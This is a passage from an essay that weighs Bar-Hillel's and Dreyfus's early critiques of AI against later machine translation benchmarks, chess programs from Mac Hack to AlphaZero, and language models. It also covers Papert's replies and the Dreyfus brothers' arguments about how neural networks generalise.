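"The box was in the pen" is no longer a fair test of a translation system. Books and web pages have explained it for decades, so the answer may be in a model's training data. A fair test needs new sentences that pose the same difficulty, preferably in pairs like Bar-Hillel's own about the pen and the inkstand, where nearly the same words need different translations.

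In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern (2012) proposed a test made of such pairs, named after Terry Winograd, an AI researcher who had published an early example in 1972. In one item, the reader is told "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big" and asked what is too big. Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. As with the box and the pen, a reader has to know which object goes inside the other and compare their sizes. Translators face the same problem, because "it" becomes *il* in French if it means the trophy and *elle* if it means the suitcase. The designers wanted items that people find easy but that a program could not solve from grammar or simple counts of which words occur together.

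At a public contest in 2016, the best program answered 58 per cent of the questions correctly, not far above guessing. In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2019) trained a language model on about 40,000 similar questions, and it answered 90 per cent of the original 273 correctly, close to the human score.

Researchers disagreed about what such scores showed. Trichelair and colleagues had found that about one item in seven in the original set could be solved by a shortcut, because one of the two candidates fits better with the words around the pronoun. In *Back to Square One* (2021), Elazar and colleagues gave credit only when a model answered both sentences of a pair correctly. A program that always chooses the trophy gets 50 per cent on single sentences but zero on pairs. Under this rule, popular language models without special training on such items did no better than chance. In *The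 Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023), written with Kocijan and others, Davis and Morgenstern themselves accepted that machines had beaten the test, but not that they had acquired common sense.

Translation systems did worse than the English scores suggest. *Wino-X* (Emelin and Sennrich, 2021) rewrote such items so that a system translating from English into German, French or Russian had to choose the right pronoun. The neural systems tested were prone to biases and failed to identify the words that determine the right pronoun. These systems already wrote fluent sentences but still lacked the ability Bar-Hillel asked for.

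Later models need far fewer examples. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 answered 87.5 per cent of the *WinoGrande* items correctly after seeing five examples, compared with 94 per cent for people. This weakens the suspicion that models succeed only because they train on thousands of similar items, though it doesn't rule out shortcuts.

Bar-Hillel claimed that no imaginable program would enable a computer to determine what "pen" means in his example sentence. A program that usually interprets new sentences of this kind correctly is a counterexample, whether or not it understands them. The evidence for such programs is direct for questions in English but less direct for translation, where it rests mainly on how well systems now handle whole documents, which are bound to contain such ambiguities.

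### The encyclopedia nobody wrote

Bar-Hillel assumed that people would have to put the missing knowledge into the machine, and he thought the task hopeless. Thirty years of attempts supported that view. Macklovitch quotes a 1992 textbook in which Hutchins and Somers judged it impossible in practice to code all the knowledge a system might need, even for fairly narrow subjects.

Developers of language models avoided having to enter facts about the world by hand. A network that has to predict the next word in many texts about toys, boxes and playpens makes fewer errors if its weights reflect what fits into what, so training pushes the weights in that direction. Developers also don't have to list the endless consequences of each fact, such as those in Bar-Hillel's example of the eight chairs, because a network can produce them when needed.

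Bar-Hillel had once hoped for something similar on a small scale. Macklovitch recounts that he had thought computers might make up for some of their own lack of knowledge by exploiting the redundancy of texts better than people do. By 1962 he believed that purely formal methods had limits that "definitely block the way" to high quality. He was thinking of clues inside the text being translated, whereas a language model also uses what it has learned from an enormous number of other texts.

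His 1953 estimate, which called for trillions of bits of storage, learning programs or a mixture of both, has held up much better. DeepSeek-V3, one of the models in the 2025 contest, has 671 billion weights, all set by training. At eight bits each, they take up about 5.4 trillion bits. Less storage can be enough, since a system built on a model with 14 billion weights ranked first in English-to-Chinese translation in the results that Kocmi and colleagues list.

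Bar-Hillel was right that nobody would write the encyclopedia. His narrower conclusion, that good translation needs some equivalent of knowledge about the world, also holds, since the systems that succeeded are the ones that absorbed a great deal of it. But he was wrong to infer that machines would have to lack this knowledge.

### Machines against professional translators

Claims that machines translate as well as people have held up poorly. In 2018 a Microsoft team made this claim for Chinese news, and other researchers soon attributed the result to weak testing. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues had professionals mark the errors in ten sets of translations, including human ones, for each of two language pairs. The professionals clearly preferred the human translations, but the crowd workers in the usual evaluations had not.

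The 2025 contest was more careful. People scored translations for 15 language pairs, most from English into another language. The texts included newspaper opinion pieces, threads from the social network Mastodon, fiction and automatic transcripts of YouTube clips. For news, speech and social media, a program picked the documents it predicted would be hardest to translate. For most pairs, professional annotators marked the errors in each translated passage and scored it from 0 to 100. They scored translations from professional agencies the same way.

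The organisers put systems into the same group when their scores did not differ reliably. According to Kocmi and colleagues, the human translation was in the top group for only six of the 15 language pairs. In the other nine, at least one machine did reliably better, and the human translation into Serbian was only in the fourth group. The human translation into Icelandic beat the best machine by 20 points, and the one into Japanese was also alone in the top group. Speech was the hardest kind of text, probably because of mistakes in the automatic transcripts. Fiction was the easiest, though all the English fiction came from one amateur story.

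This is close to the comparison required by Bar-Hillel's standard, the average qualified translator. By that measure, fully automatic high-quality translation exists for several language pairs and kinds of text. The result is less secure than it looks, because different agencies supplied the human translations, and a low score for those translations may be due to a weak agency. A system can also score well on average and still make a few very bad errors.

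The organisers changed the test again for 2026. WMT (2026) lists 23 language pairs, including English into Kazakh, Northern Sámi and Ligurian. Each text comes with instructions, such as using a formal tone or following a glossary, and ignoring them counts as a translation error. Human judges were to score nearly all the entries. But many pairs have no human translation for comparison, and the organisers encouraged translators to produce the remaining translations by correcting machine output. The new design is better for ranking machines but less useful for answering Bar-Hillel's question.

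Kanojia, Lo and colleagues built their entry with a program that picked one translation of each document from the output of several models. *In the Blind* (2026), their paper on the entry, reports that the judges scored it within two points of the strongest systems on a 100-point scale when the program had picked translations by a leading general-purpose model, but 14 to 17 points behind them when it had picked translations by an open model specialised in translation. These scores compare machines only with other machines. In a separate study, *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), machines surpassed the human translation on accuracy, but the ranking of systems changed with the scoring method. Bar-Hillel thought accuracy would be the hardest quality for machines to achieve, since it depends on getting the meaning right.

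### Errors that read well

Bar-Hillel had warned against smooth output that conceals mistakes, and neural translation made this problem worse before it got better. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) trained systems on one kind of text, such as law or medicine, and tested them on another. On the unfamiliar text, the neural systems sometimes produced fluent sentences that had lost the meaning of the source entirely. Statistical systems tended to produce visibly bad text instead.

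Programs that score translations can be misled in the same way. Kanojia and colleagues had seven models translate 3,277 documents, several of them under more than one prompt. Scoring programs that saw the source text, but no human translation, rated the candidates, and an early version of the team's selection program kept the highest-rated one for each document. A language detector flagged 154 of the selected translations as being in the wrong language. Nine of these were false alarms about Indonesian, but the rest included 51 documents in fluent Russian that should have been in Kazakh, an error a Kazakh reader would notice at once. The scoring programs had rated the Russian higher than the correct translations, so a developer who relied on them would have counted these documents as successes.

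Such errors are one reason professionals still edit machine translations. This editing is now worthwhile, which it was not in 1962, when Bar-Hillel gave up on his partnership of machine and editor. Plitt and Masselot (2010) timed twelve translators at the software company Autodesk and found that they worked 74 per cent faster on average when correcting statistical output than when translating from scratch. That experiment is weak evidence of how much editing today's output needs, and the WMT scores don't measure this, because WMT judges rate quality without timing editors.

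People may still improve on machine translation. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) ranked the 2026 entries with an automatic scorer. Machine output that people had corrected came out best, with an average rank of 1.3, while translations that people had made from scratch averaged 13.3. The scorer's designers acknowledge that it may favor polished text. If human judges agree with its ranking, Bar-Hillel's partnership of human and machine produces better translations than either does alone.

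### The last few per cent

Bar-Hillel correctly expected the remaining work to take many times the effort already spent. It took decades, far more money than the field had spent in his day, and several changes of method. Much of the later spending went on general-purpose language models, so nobody can say exactly how much of it was for translation.

Bar-Hillel also thought that a few per cent would remain out of reach despite every conceivable effort. No test can conclusively refute this, because some errors will always remain. But the hard cases have changed. *North Small Translate* (2026), a paper on the company Cohere's own translation model, describes an earlier WMT test set as mostly "solved" by the best systems and the 2026 set as much harder. If a fixed share of ordinary text were out of reach, the organisers would not have needed to look for more difficult documents. Remaining errors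 also don't show that machines fall short of his standard, since average translators make errors too.

The 80% fallacy also assumes that the last 20 per cent will be done by continuing the work that produced the first 80. Developers of statistical systems instead discarded the rules, and their systems learned the easy words again along with the hard ones. The words left over were hard to handle with rules, but that gave little indication of how much effort a different method would need.

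## What pattern did Dreyfus see in the first years of AI, and was he right about chess?

Bar-Hillel took most of his evidence from machine translation. Dreyfus claimed that researchers throughout AI had followed the same pattern of succeeding with simple tasks, making large claims, and then running into unexpected difficulties. He presented this argument in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, which grew out of an informal talk at RAND in August 1964. Chess was his most detailed example, and the one where later events most clearly tested his claims.

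### Success, then stagnation

Dreyfus divided early AI research into game playing, problem solving, language translation and pattern recognition. He thought game playing had produced perhaps the most impressive work. By 1955 Arthur Samuel had a program that played a fair game of checkers (draughts), and an improved version beat a former Connecticut champion. Chess also began well. In 1956 a group at Los Alamos wrote a program that could beat a beginner on a six-by-six board. A year later Alex Bernstein's program played two "passable amateur games" on the full board, and in 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon described a more elaborate program that was not yet fully debugged.

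People soon claimed more for chess programs than the programs could do. In 1959 the philosopher Michael Scriven wrote that machines were "already capable of a good game". In October 1960 Newell, Shaw and Simon's program lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. In Dreyfus's view, the only improvement in the nine years since Los Alamos was that machines now played badly on the full board instead of a small one.

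Problem solving took a similar course. After the early results of the Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver, Simon wrote that the mystery surrounding "intuition" and "judgment" was beginning to dissolve. In December 1962 Newell listed the difficulties of organising such programs and admitted that most remained unsolved to some extent. Dreyfus knew of no progress on them since. The clearest failed forecast came from Herbert Gelernter, whose program was proving theorems in school geometry by 1959. A year later he wrote that hardly an expert doubted that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but they had proved none by then.

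On translation, Dreyfus relied heavily on Bar-Hillel. He added that five government agencies had spent about $16 million in the ten years since Anthony Oettinger of Harvard produced the first mechanical dictionary. Oettinger now called the outlook for fully automatic high-quality translation grim, and his laboratory had dropped its work on Russian.

In pattern recognition, programs could transcribe hand-sent Morse code and learn to recognise hand-printed letters, but a programmer usually had to specify the features to look for. Forecasts for a machine that could read print became less optimistic. In 1957 the translation researcher Erwin Reifler expected one within about two years. In 1959 even Bar-Hillel repeated an estimate that a reliable and versatile one was five years away. By 1963 Oettinger expected that, for the foreseeable future, such machines would handle only very uniform material,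 such as ordinary typescript.

This record fits the pattern less neatly than Dreyfus implied. Samuel's checkers program had kept improving, and Dreyfus himself said that pattern recognition had no simple early successes. That leaves chess, problem solving and translation, each with a record of ten years or less. The failures in these fields were enough to discredit forecasts whose deadlines had passed and to cast doubt on similar ones. They were weaker evidence about the following decades, because research can stall for reasons unrelated to the limits of machines.

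### Lead into gold

In his title, Dreyfus was comparing AI researchers to alchemists who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt. Encouraged by this success, the alchemists spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold and, as Dreyfus put it, produced many beautifully coloured solutions but not a speck of gold. The editors Feigenbaum and Feldman had argued that nobody had shown any insurmountable hurdle on the way to human intelligence. Dreyfus rewrote their passage so that a fifteenth-century alchemist makes the same argument about the search for the philosopher's stone.

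The parody is fair, because the lack of a proof that something is impossible is not evidence that it will happen. But the comparison with alchemy, like the one with climbing a tree, assumes that the method cannot reach the goal. Dreyfus pointed out that people did eventually make gold from lead, but only by changing the atomic nucleus, which chemical reactions leave unchanged. Nobody in 1965 had a comparable theory of why digital computers had to fail, so Dreyfus had to supply one for the comparison to hold.

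### Zeroing in and counting out

Dreyfus began with Newell and Simon's published record of a chess player thinking aloud. The player notices that an enemy rook is undefended. He then works out that if he pushes a pawn and the bishop retreats, he can give check with his queen and capture the rook. Dreyfus called noticing the rook "zeroing in" and working out the moves "counting out". Newell, Shaw and Simon had estimated that a player considers far fewer than 100 positions before a move, so this player is unlikely to have found the rook by consciously checking one possibility after another.

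Dreyfus doubted that the player had first searched unconsciously. If that search was fast and accurate, he argued, it was strange that the player then switched to slow, conscious counting out. He suggested instead that the player relied on "fringe consciousness", a marginal awareness of the whole board that makes one part of it look promising. He also thought that people solve problems by telling the essential from the inessential, and that they cope with language by tolerating ambiguity, making the meaning only as precise as their purpose requires. Recognising patterns, in his view, takes all three abilities. Programs had succeeded where counting out was enough and had stalled where people use these abilities.

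Dreyfus's argument against unconscious search is weak. The brain might use a rough, fast search to find a few candidate moves and a slower one to check them. Even a correct account of how people play would not show that a machine has to play the same way. A review of Dreyfus's 1972 book in The New York Review of Books added that telling the essential from the inessential is part of what solving a complex problem means, not a special method for doing it. Saying that machines cannot do it therefore repeats the claim that they cannot solve such problems, without giving a reason. Dreyfus had not shown that a machine needs the feeling of zeroing in to find the move, though that feeling may well be peculiar to living players.

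### Four areas of intelligent activity

With these abilities, Dreyfus sorted intelligent activity into four areas, according to how far he thought a digital computer could go in each.

| Area | What marks it | Examples | Dreyfus's verdict in 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associationistic | Meaning and context do not matter | Word-by-word translation, memorising nonsense syllables | Programmable |
| Simple formal | Explicit rules, and few enough possibilities to calculate | Noughts and crosses, checkers, reading a typed page | Programmable |
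| Complex formal | Explicit rules, but too many possibilities to try them all | Chess, go, finding complex patterns in noise | Programmable only to a small extent |
| Non-formal | Meaning depends on a context that nobody has spelled out | Riddles, translating a natural language, recognising distorted patterns | Not programmable |

Dreyfus meant this classification to explain why the first-step inference fails. Researchers who placed all intelligent behaviour on one continuum took success in the two programmable areas as a sign that they would succeed in the others. If the areas are separate, a good checkers program is no evidence that a program will one day understand a riddle.

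Chess is an awkward case for Dreyfus because its rules are as explicit as those of checkers, and the two games differ only in how much calculation they require. Dreyfus conceded that the difference between simple and complex formal systems need not be absolute, but held that in practice it becomes a difference in kind. But a boundary that depends on how much a machine can calculate will move when machines get faster or programmers find ways to calculate less.

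### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on AI with Minsky at MIT, wrote an angry reply to Dreyfus, who also taught there. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968) distinguished three claims: that digital computers have a limit somewhere, that AI was stagnating, and that the limit lay not far beyond what programs could already do. The argument for a limit was a priori, meaning that it did not depend on experiments, while stagnation was a matter of fact. Papert complained that Dreyfus used the three claims to support one another. The existence of a limit somewhere has no bearing on whether a program can learn to play chess, and a few slow years cannot show that a fundamental limit is close.

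Dreyfus did reason in both directions. He used the separateness of the areas to explain the stagnation, and he wrote that current difficulties suggested that the areas were separate. This is not necessarily circular, since scientists often support a hypothesis by what it explains. But the support is only as good as the case against other explanations, and Papert had several:

- **Bugs.** The early chess programs had played so few games that they were almost certainly full of programming errors.
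- **Small machines and little effort.** Dreyfus never asked whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do better. The experiments he discussed had taken far less programming than a new programming language.
- **Money.** The budget for reaching the moon was some 10,000 times the budget for print readers. A machine could already read print, and the difficulty was to make it cheaper than a typist. By 1968 several dozen kinds were on sale.
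- **Maturity.** The first aviation pioneers built and flew whole aircraft, whereas a metallurgist may later make a fundamental contribution without being able to build one. Someone who counts only finished machines will mistake such work for stagnation.

Papert also thought Dreyfus was out of date. Most of the programs Dreyfus discussed came from a 1963 anthology that reprinted some of the earliest work.

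Maturity is the least convincing of these explanations, because an alchemist could have offered it too. Bugs and machine size are better explanations, since anyone could test them by debugging a program or running it on a larger computer. But if the experiments were too small to reveal a limit, they were also too small to support Simon's forecast that machines would soon handle the full range of human problems.

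Papert also listed errors about particular programs. Dreyfus had accused Simon of announcing a chess endgame program in 1962 and keeping quiet about his difficulties. According to Papert, the "program" was a set of rules that human subjects followed to find checkmates in the middle game. Four months after the announcement, Newell, Shaw and Simon called the play of existing programs mediocre, in an article that Dreyfus quoted. Dreyfus had also ridiculed the cybernetician Ross Ashby for praising a computer's proof of an elementary theorem about isosceles triangles. Papert replied that Gelernter's program had proved harder theorems, and that the proof Ashby praised predated the program and came from a trial by hand of rules that Minsky proposed in 1956.

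One of the errors affects the classification itself. Dreyfus had written that a checkers program can explore all possibilities up to twenty moves ahead. Papert put the average number of legal moves at about seven in checkers and thirty in chess. At seven moves a turn, twenty moves of checkers allow about 80,000 trillion sequences, and a machine that examined a million of them a second would need about 2,500 years. So checkers was not calculable in the way Dreyfus supposed. Papert suggested instead that Samuel got better results because he had worked on his program with more dedication than any equally gifted programmer had given to chess.

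Most of these corrections weaken Dreyfus's charge that researchers had misled the public, but the chess programs of 1960 were still weak. Papert needed a program that played well to answer the charge of stagnation, and he had one by the time he wrote.

### What Dreyfus said about chess

Describing the state of the field in 1965, Dreyfus wrote, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess". People often remember him as having said that computers would never play good chess, which simplifies what he wrote.

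Dreyfus's statements about the future of computer chess are in tension. He noted that a program which prunes its search will sometimes discard a winning move, so there would always be games that people could win and machines could not. But he called this "only a practical objection" for a finite game with fixed rules, since a computer could in principle calculate every line of play.

A few pages later, Dreyfus described a deeper obstacle. A chess program has to judge positions, so it needs some definition of danger. Whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is attacking and whether a forced checkmate is coming. But Dreyfus argued that at some point the programmer will have to define these factors in terms of which pieces are in danger. A program that tried to take everything into account would go round in a loop, and one that judged each factor separately would play crudely.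 If programmers kept refining the definitions, he thought, the program's limits would eventually become "a matter of principle rather than simply of practice".

Papert answered with a pair of equations, x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. Each unknown depends on the other, yet the equations have a solution, x = 100 and y = 1. Programmers also routinely define things in terms of themselves. The factorial of a number n is n times the factorial of n − 1, and the factorial of 0 is 1. Each step brings the number closer to 0, so the calculation ends. A chess program can define danger in a similar way if it looks a fixed number of moves ahead, because each move it tries leaves one fewer to look ahead.

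Dreyfus placed chess in one of the two areas where he said significant developments would have to wait for a different kind of computer, and he called the attempt to treat such systems as if they were non-formal "doomed to failure". He never wrote that a computer would not become world champion, but his argument is still a forecast that digital computers would not master chess, because a computer that can neither calculate everything nor judge positions well has no way to do so. He hedged this forecast, calling the boundary "near" in one place and saying only that it "may be near" in another.

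### Mac Hack and Deep Blue

In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play against Mac Hack, a program Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. The SIGART newsletter printed the game, with Dreyfus's remark about amateur chess as the only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had stated a fact, not made a prediction.

The wording of the remark supports Dreyfus, but the 1965 paper uses the weakness of chess programs as part of its evidence for stagnation, and stagnation as its evidence that the boundary is near. Papert pressed him on whether Mac Hack was a significant development. If it was not significant because it played only respectable tournament chess, then Dreyfus's limit lay above the level of most human players, and researchers who hoped for ordinary human competence were not deluding themselves. If it was significant, then Dreyfus had put the limit in the wrong place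 for chess, and his method might be just as unreliable elsewhere. One win against Dreyfus doesn't show how strong Mac Hack was, but Papert's dilemma applies to any program that plays at tournament level.

Thirty years later, in May 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them with a formula its engineers built with the help of grandmasters.

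In three minutes Deep Blue could examine about 36 billion positions. With thirty legal moves in each position, that is enough to try every sequence of seven moves, counting White's and Black's moves separately. A method called alpha-beta search let it look further. Once the program finds a reply that makes a move worse than one it has already examined, it ignores all other replies to that move. Skipping those replies never changes the result of the search, and at best it roughly doubles the depth. Dreyfus had written that all heuristics of the time either excluded some moves that might be good or left the risk of exponential growth. With alpha-beta search, the number of positions to examine still grows exponentially with depth, but slowly enough for a fast machine to play very well.

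Deep search also made up for crude judgement. A program with a poor definition of danger can still find that a piece is in danger if it searches far enough ahead to reach the capture. Deep Blue therefore did not need anything like fringe consciousness to beat the best human player. Dreyfus had acknowledged in 1965 that only experiment could show how far faster machines and clever heuristics would get, and in chess they got past the barrier he expected to stop them.

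Simon had predicted that a computer would be champion by 1967, so he was wrong by thirty years. Dreyfus was right to distrust that date. He also foresaw that a player who zeroed in on a promising area and let a machine count out the alternatives would be "a formidable opponent". In 1998 Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in which each had a computer's help.

### Programs that taught themselves

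Deep Blue depended on chess knowledge that people had put into it. AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with only the rules. Its neural network took in a position and produced a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who would win. A search then concentrated on the moves that the network favoured. AlphaZero played against itself, at first almost at random. After each batch of games, a training program adjusted the network's weights to bring its move probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual results.

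After about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, one of the best conventional chess programs. In a match of 1,000 games, it won 155, lost six and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

This division of labour resembles the one Dreyfus saw in human players. The network picks out promising moves, much as a player zeroes in, and the search counts out the consequences. The small number of positions searched suggests he was right that a quick overall judgement can replace an enormous amount of counting. But AlphaZero runs on digital computers, and there is no need to suppose that it is conscious of anything. It also mastered go, another game Dreyfus had put among the complex formal systems.

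Yet none of these programs came close to general intelligence. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon had written that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Deep Blue could play chess at the highest level and do almost nothing else. AlphaZero used one learning method for chess, go and the Japanese game of shogi, but DeepMind had to train a separate network for each. Papert had expected this in 1968, when he compared a program that does just one thing well to an idiot savant. He thought intelligence depends on a large body of knowledge, so no small experiment would produce much intelligence.

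Chess therefore counts against Dreyfus's claim of a barrier but supports his complaint about first steps. Researchers got from the first legal moves to beating the world champion, but their best programs were still narrow. Some of the techniques were more general than the programs. Neural networks trained on their own results are useful well beyond board games, while Deep Blue's chess chips and scoring formula were useful for little but chess.

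### Grading the 1965 paper

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) chose Dreyfus's attack on AI as one of five case studies in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. They judged him by what people could have known in 1965. He had no expertise in AI, and they thought readers at the time had good reason to find him implausible. Even so, they called his predictions astoundingly prescient. He had foreseen that the optimism about AI would fade, and he had understood how much trouble ambiguity and context would cause. They thought he went wrong mainly by pushing his conclusions to extremes.

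They credit Dreyfus with correctly predicting that decent chess computers were still a long way off, but this example is doubtful. Mac Hack beat him two years later, so he was right only if "decent" means much better than an ordinary amateur.

A commenter on the online version objected to praising Dreyfus. If three quarters of the items in a data set belong to class A, a program that always answers "A" will be right 75 per cent of the time without having learned anything. The commenter argued that Dreyfus likewise answered "never" to everything that was not trivially possible. This is a sensible test for forecasters, but it misdescribes the 1965 paper. Dreyfus expected further progress in the simple formal area and expected people and computers to work well together. He also gave reasons for expecting trouble in particular places, which a program that always gives the same answer does not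 do. His reasons should be judged separately from his forecasts, and they were better for language than for chess.

Whether Dreyfus was right also depends on what he was criticising. Some of his defenders think he meant only the programs and methods of 1965, which fell far short of human intelligence, and parts of the text support this reading. He granted that a digital computer could in principle simulate the brain by solving the equations that describe its physics and chemistry, although nobody knew the equations and the calculation would take far too long. In his 1972 book he called it "an empirical question" how far heuristic programs could go in areas such as chess.

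But he drew a much wider conclusion. He set out to show that digital computers had a boundary, "near or far off", and said that nothing could be done directly towards building intelligent machines until researchers had a different kind of machine. In a 1967 article, which Papert quotes, he wrote that intelligent behaviour "cannot be exhibited" by digital computers. Dreyfus later said that he had never claimed that achievements in AI were impossible. The case study finds no reason to prefer this later account to the original text, and what he originally wrote about digital computers supports that judgement.

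So Dreyfus's defenders make him right by leaving out his main conclusion. He used the programs of 1965 as evidence for a claim about the limits of digital computers in general. Translation is a harder test of that claim than chess, because he put translation in the non-formal area, which he thought digital computers could never handle. Yet systems running on digital computers now match professional translators on some texts.

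## Does Dreyfus's critique apply to neural networks and language models?

Dreyfus first attacked programs that followed hand-written rules, but he also wrote about neural networks when they came back into fashion in the 1980s. He and his brother Stuart discussed them in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), and he returned to them in the introduction to *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), a new edition of his 1972 book. He thought networks had escaped the mistake that was ruining symbolic AI but faced a different problem, how to generalise from examples the way people do. He died in 2017, before language models became widely available, so others have had to work out how much of his critique applies to them.

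### Machines without a theory

Network researchers had their own history of first-step thinking. In 1956 Frank Rosenblatt trained his perceptron, a simple network, to sort certain patterns, and by 1959 he was calling it the first machine "capable of having original ideas". In 1969 Minsky and Papert proved that single-layer networks could not compute some simple properties of an image, such as whether it contains an odd or even number of points, unless they were impractically large. The proofs did not cover networks with more layers, but most researchers concluded that networks had no future. They had committed the first-step fallacy in reverse, inferring from an early failure that the whole approach would fail. Dreyfus and Dreyfus thought it had been too early to write off either school.

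Hubert Dreyfus traced the optimism of symbolic AI to assumptions about the brain, the mind, knowledge and the world. Together, these implied that someone could write down a person's understanding as facts and rules. The designer of a neural network doesn't have to believe this, because the network learns from examples. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart concluded that network research did not depend on the false assumption "that there must be a theory of every domain".

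In 1992 Dreyfus found support for this view in NETtalk, a network that learned to read English aloud. Researchers gave it seven characters at a time, along with the correct pronunciation of the middle one. Its output was noise at first but became speech that listeners could follow. When the researchers trained it from different starting weights, they found no features that every version had learned to detect. This suggested to Dreyfus that a skill needs no theory behind it. In an endnote he acknowledged that NETtalk had some consistent structure, but argued that it reflected the correct pronunciations as well as the text. He also withdrew an argument from the 1988 essay because it begged the question.

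Whether language models have anything like a theory of their subject is still in dispute. According to *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they automate language rather than cognition, because they work with regularities in text and not with representations of the world. That is too sweeping, because a network of the same general design can build a model of its domain that nobody wrote for it. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained such a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It never saw a board, but the researchers could read the state of each square from its internal activity, and when they altered that activity, the moves it predicted changed to match. This result is a problem for Dreyfus's idea of skill without theory, but it does not support the programme he attacked, in which people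 had to supply the model.

### What counts as the same type?

A useful network has to give the right answer for inputs it has never seen. Its designers call this generalising to further inputs of the same type, and the brothers asked what "the same type" means. Suppose a network learns from three examples, in which 1 gives 1, 2 gives 2 and 3 gives 4. At least two simple rules fit:

| Input n | Doubling each time: 2^(n − 1) | Adding 1, then 2, then 3: 1 + n(n − 1)/2 |
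|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 |
| 10 | 512 | 46 |

The three examples fit both rules equally well. A fourth example would distinguish these two, but infinitely many other rules would still fit. For any number c, adding c(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3) to the doubling rule leaves the first three answers unchanged, and multiplying the added term by (n − 4) keeps the fourth unchanged too. People ignore such rules because they share a sense of what is simple and reasonable. If a network answers 7 where its designer expected 8, the designer can call this a failure to generalise, but one could equally say that the network had been following a different rule all along.

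Dreyfus illustrated the danger with a story about the US army, which had trained a network to find tanks in photographs of a forest. The network did well even on photographs held back from training, but failed completely on a new set taken later. The original pictures with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows. Dreyfus gave no source, and the story may be a legend, but researchers have documented similar cases. Zech and colleagues found in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018) that networks could tell almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from. Pneumonia was far more common in one hospital's images than in the others', so recognising the hospital helped a network guess the diagnosis, but would not help it at a new hospital.

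Designers usually deal with this by restricting the rules a network can learn. The brothers objected that such a network only exhibits the designer's intelligence for one context and lacks the common sense to adapt to others. They wrote that a network may have to share the size, architecture and initial connections of the human brain to generalise as people do. They added that to learn from its own experience, it must also share our needs, desires and emotions and have a humanlike body, with its "vulnerability to injury".

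The Dreyfus brothers are right that a network needs some bias towards the generalisations people find natural, since examples alone never determine a rule. But their conclusion that only a humanlike body and brain can provide this bias does not follow. A network might also learn it from a large enough record of what people have said and done.

### The route Dreyfus left out

Dreyfus ended his 1992 introduction with a dilemma. Researchers could try to write down everything a person understands by virtue of being human, which he thought hopeless. Or they could build a device that learns, but it would have to be enough like a person to learn the right things, which he thought at least as unlikely. Developers of language models instead train a device very unlike a person on an enormous amount of text that people wrote.

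Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT still can't do (but we might do with it)*, argue that Dreyfus overlooked this kind of machine, and that ChatGPT would have forced him to revisit his critique. Their early example is Deep Blue, which stored 700,000 grandmaster games. When a position had occurred in one of those games, Deep Blue gave a bonus to moves that strong players had often chosen with success. In some positions it played the proven move without searching. Dreyfus had argued that experts cannot put their know-how into rules, but Deep Blue's engineers did not need them to, because the recorded moves already contained the results of that know-how.

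The comparison is a good one, but Deep Blue's record of past games helped only in positions that someone had already reached. A language model has to respond to sentences nobody has written before, so it must generalise, which raises the question about types again. Gulati, Miranda and colleagues tested this in *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025) by changing the variable names and constants in problems from a university mathematics competition. To a mathematician, the altered problems are of the same type as the originals. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o1-preview, solved 41.9 per cent of the originals, but its accuracy was 19.6 percentage points lower on the altered versions. Some of its success therefore came from familiarity with the particular problems. The result may not hold for models released after 2024, but it shows how a high score can hide the ambiguity that worried the Dreyfus brothers.

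Dreyfus's premise that people would have to supply intelligence as rules and facts no longer applies, but some writers still rely on it. Schuering and Schmid, in *What Can Computers Do Now?* (2024), suggest that developers cannot build a creative machine because they cannot put into words how creativity works. That would be an obstacle if developers had to program creativity by hand, but they can train a network on stories and poems without explaining how people write them.

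Dreyfus anticipated part of this and meant it as a criticism. He wrote that when a person chooses the examples, it is the person "who is furnishing the intelligence", and the network merely captures it in its connections. This is largely right about where a model's abilities come from. But it does not limit what the model can do, because the model can use the captured know-how to solve problems that the people who supplied it never saw.

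### Has attention solved the relevance problem?

Bar-Hillel had asked McCarthy how a machine would pick out the few facts that matter. Dreyfus thought neural networks had the same problem in a circular form. To know which features of a situation are relevant, one has to know what sort of situation it is, and to know that, one has to recall relevant past situations. He imagined a baseball manager who consults a computer and sends in a substitute batter. The owner complains that the substitute has the lower batting average. The manager replies that the substitute's average is higher in day games, and the owner answers that it is lower against left-handed pitchers. The computer can supply any number of such figures, but Dreyfus thought the manager could know only from experience which of them mattered that day.

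One proposal at the time was to keep statistics on how each feature affected results. Dreyfus saw that a feature may matter only in combination with others, and 100 features form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. A feature may also matter only in some situations, so the program would need separate statistics for each situation. Finally, there is no limit to the features that might be relevant, and nobody knew how a program could add new ones to its list.

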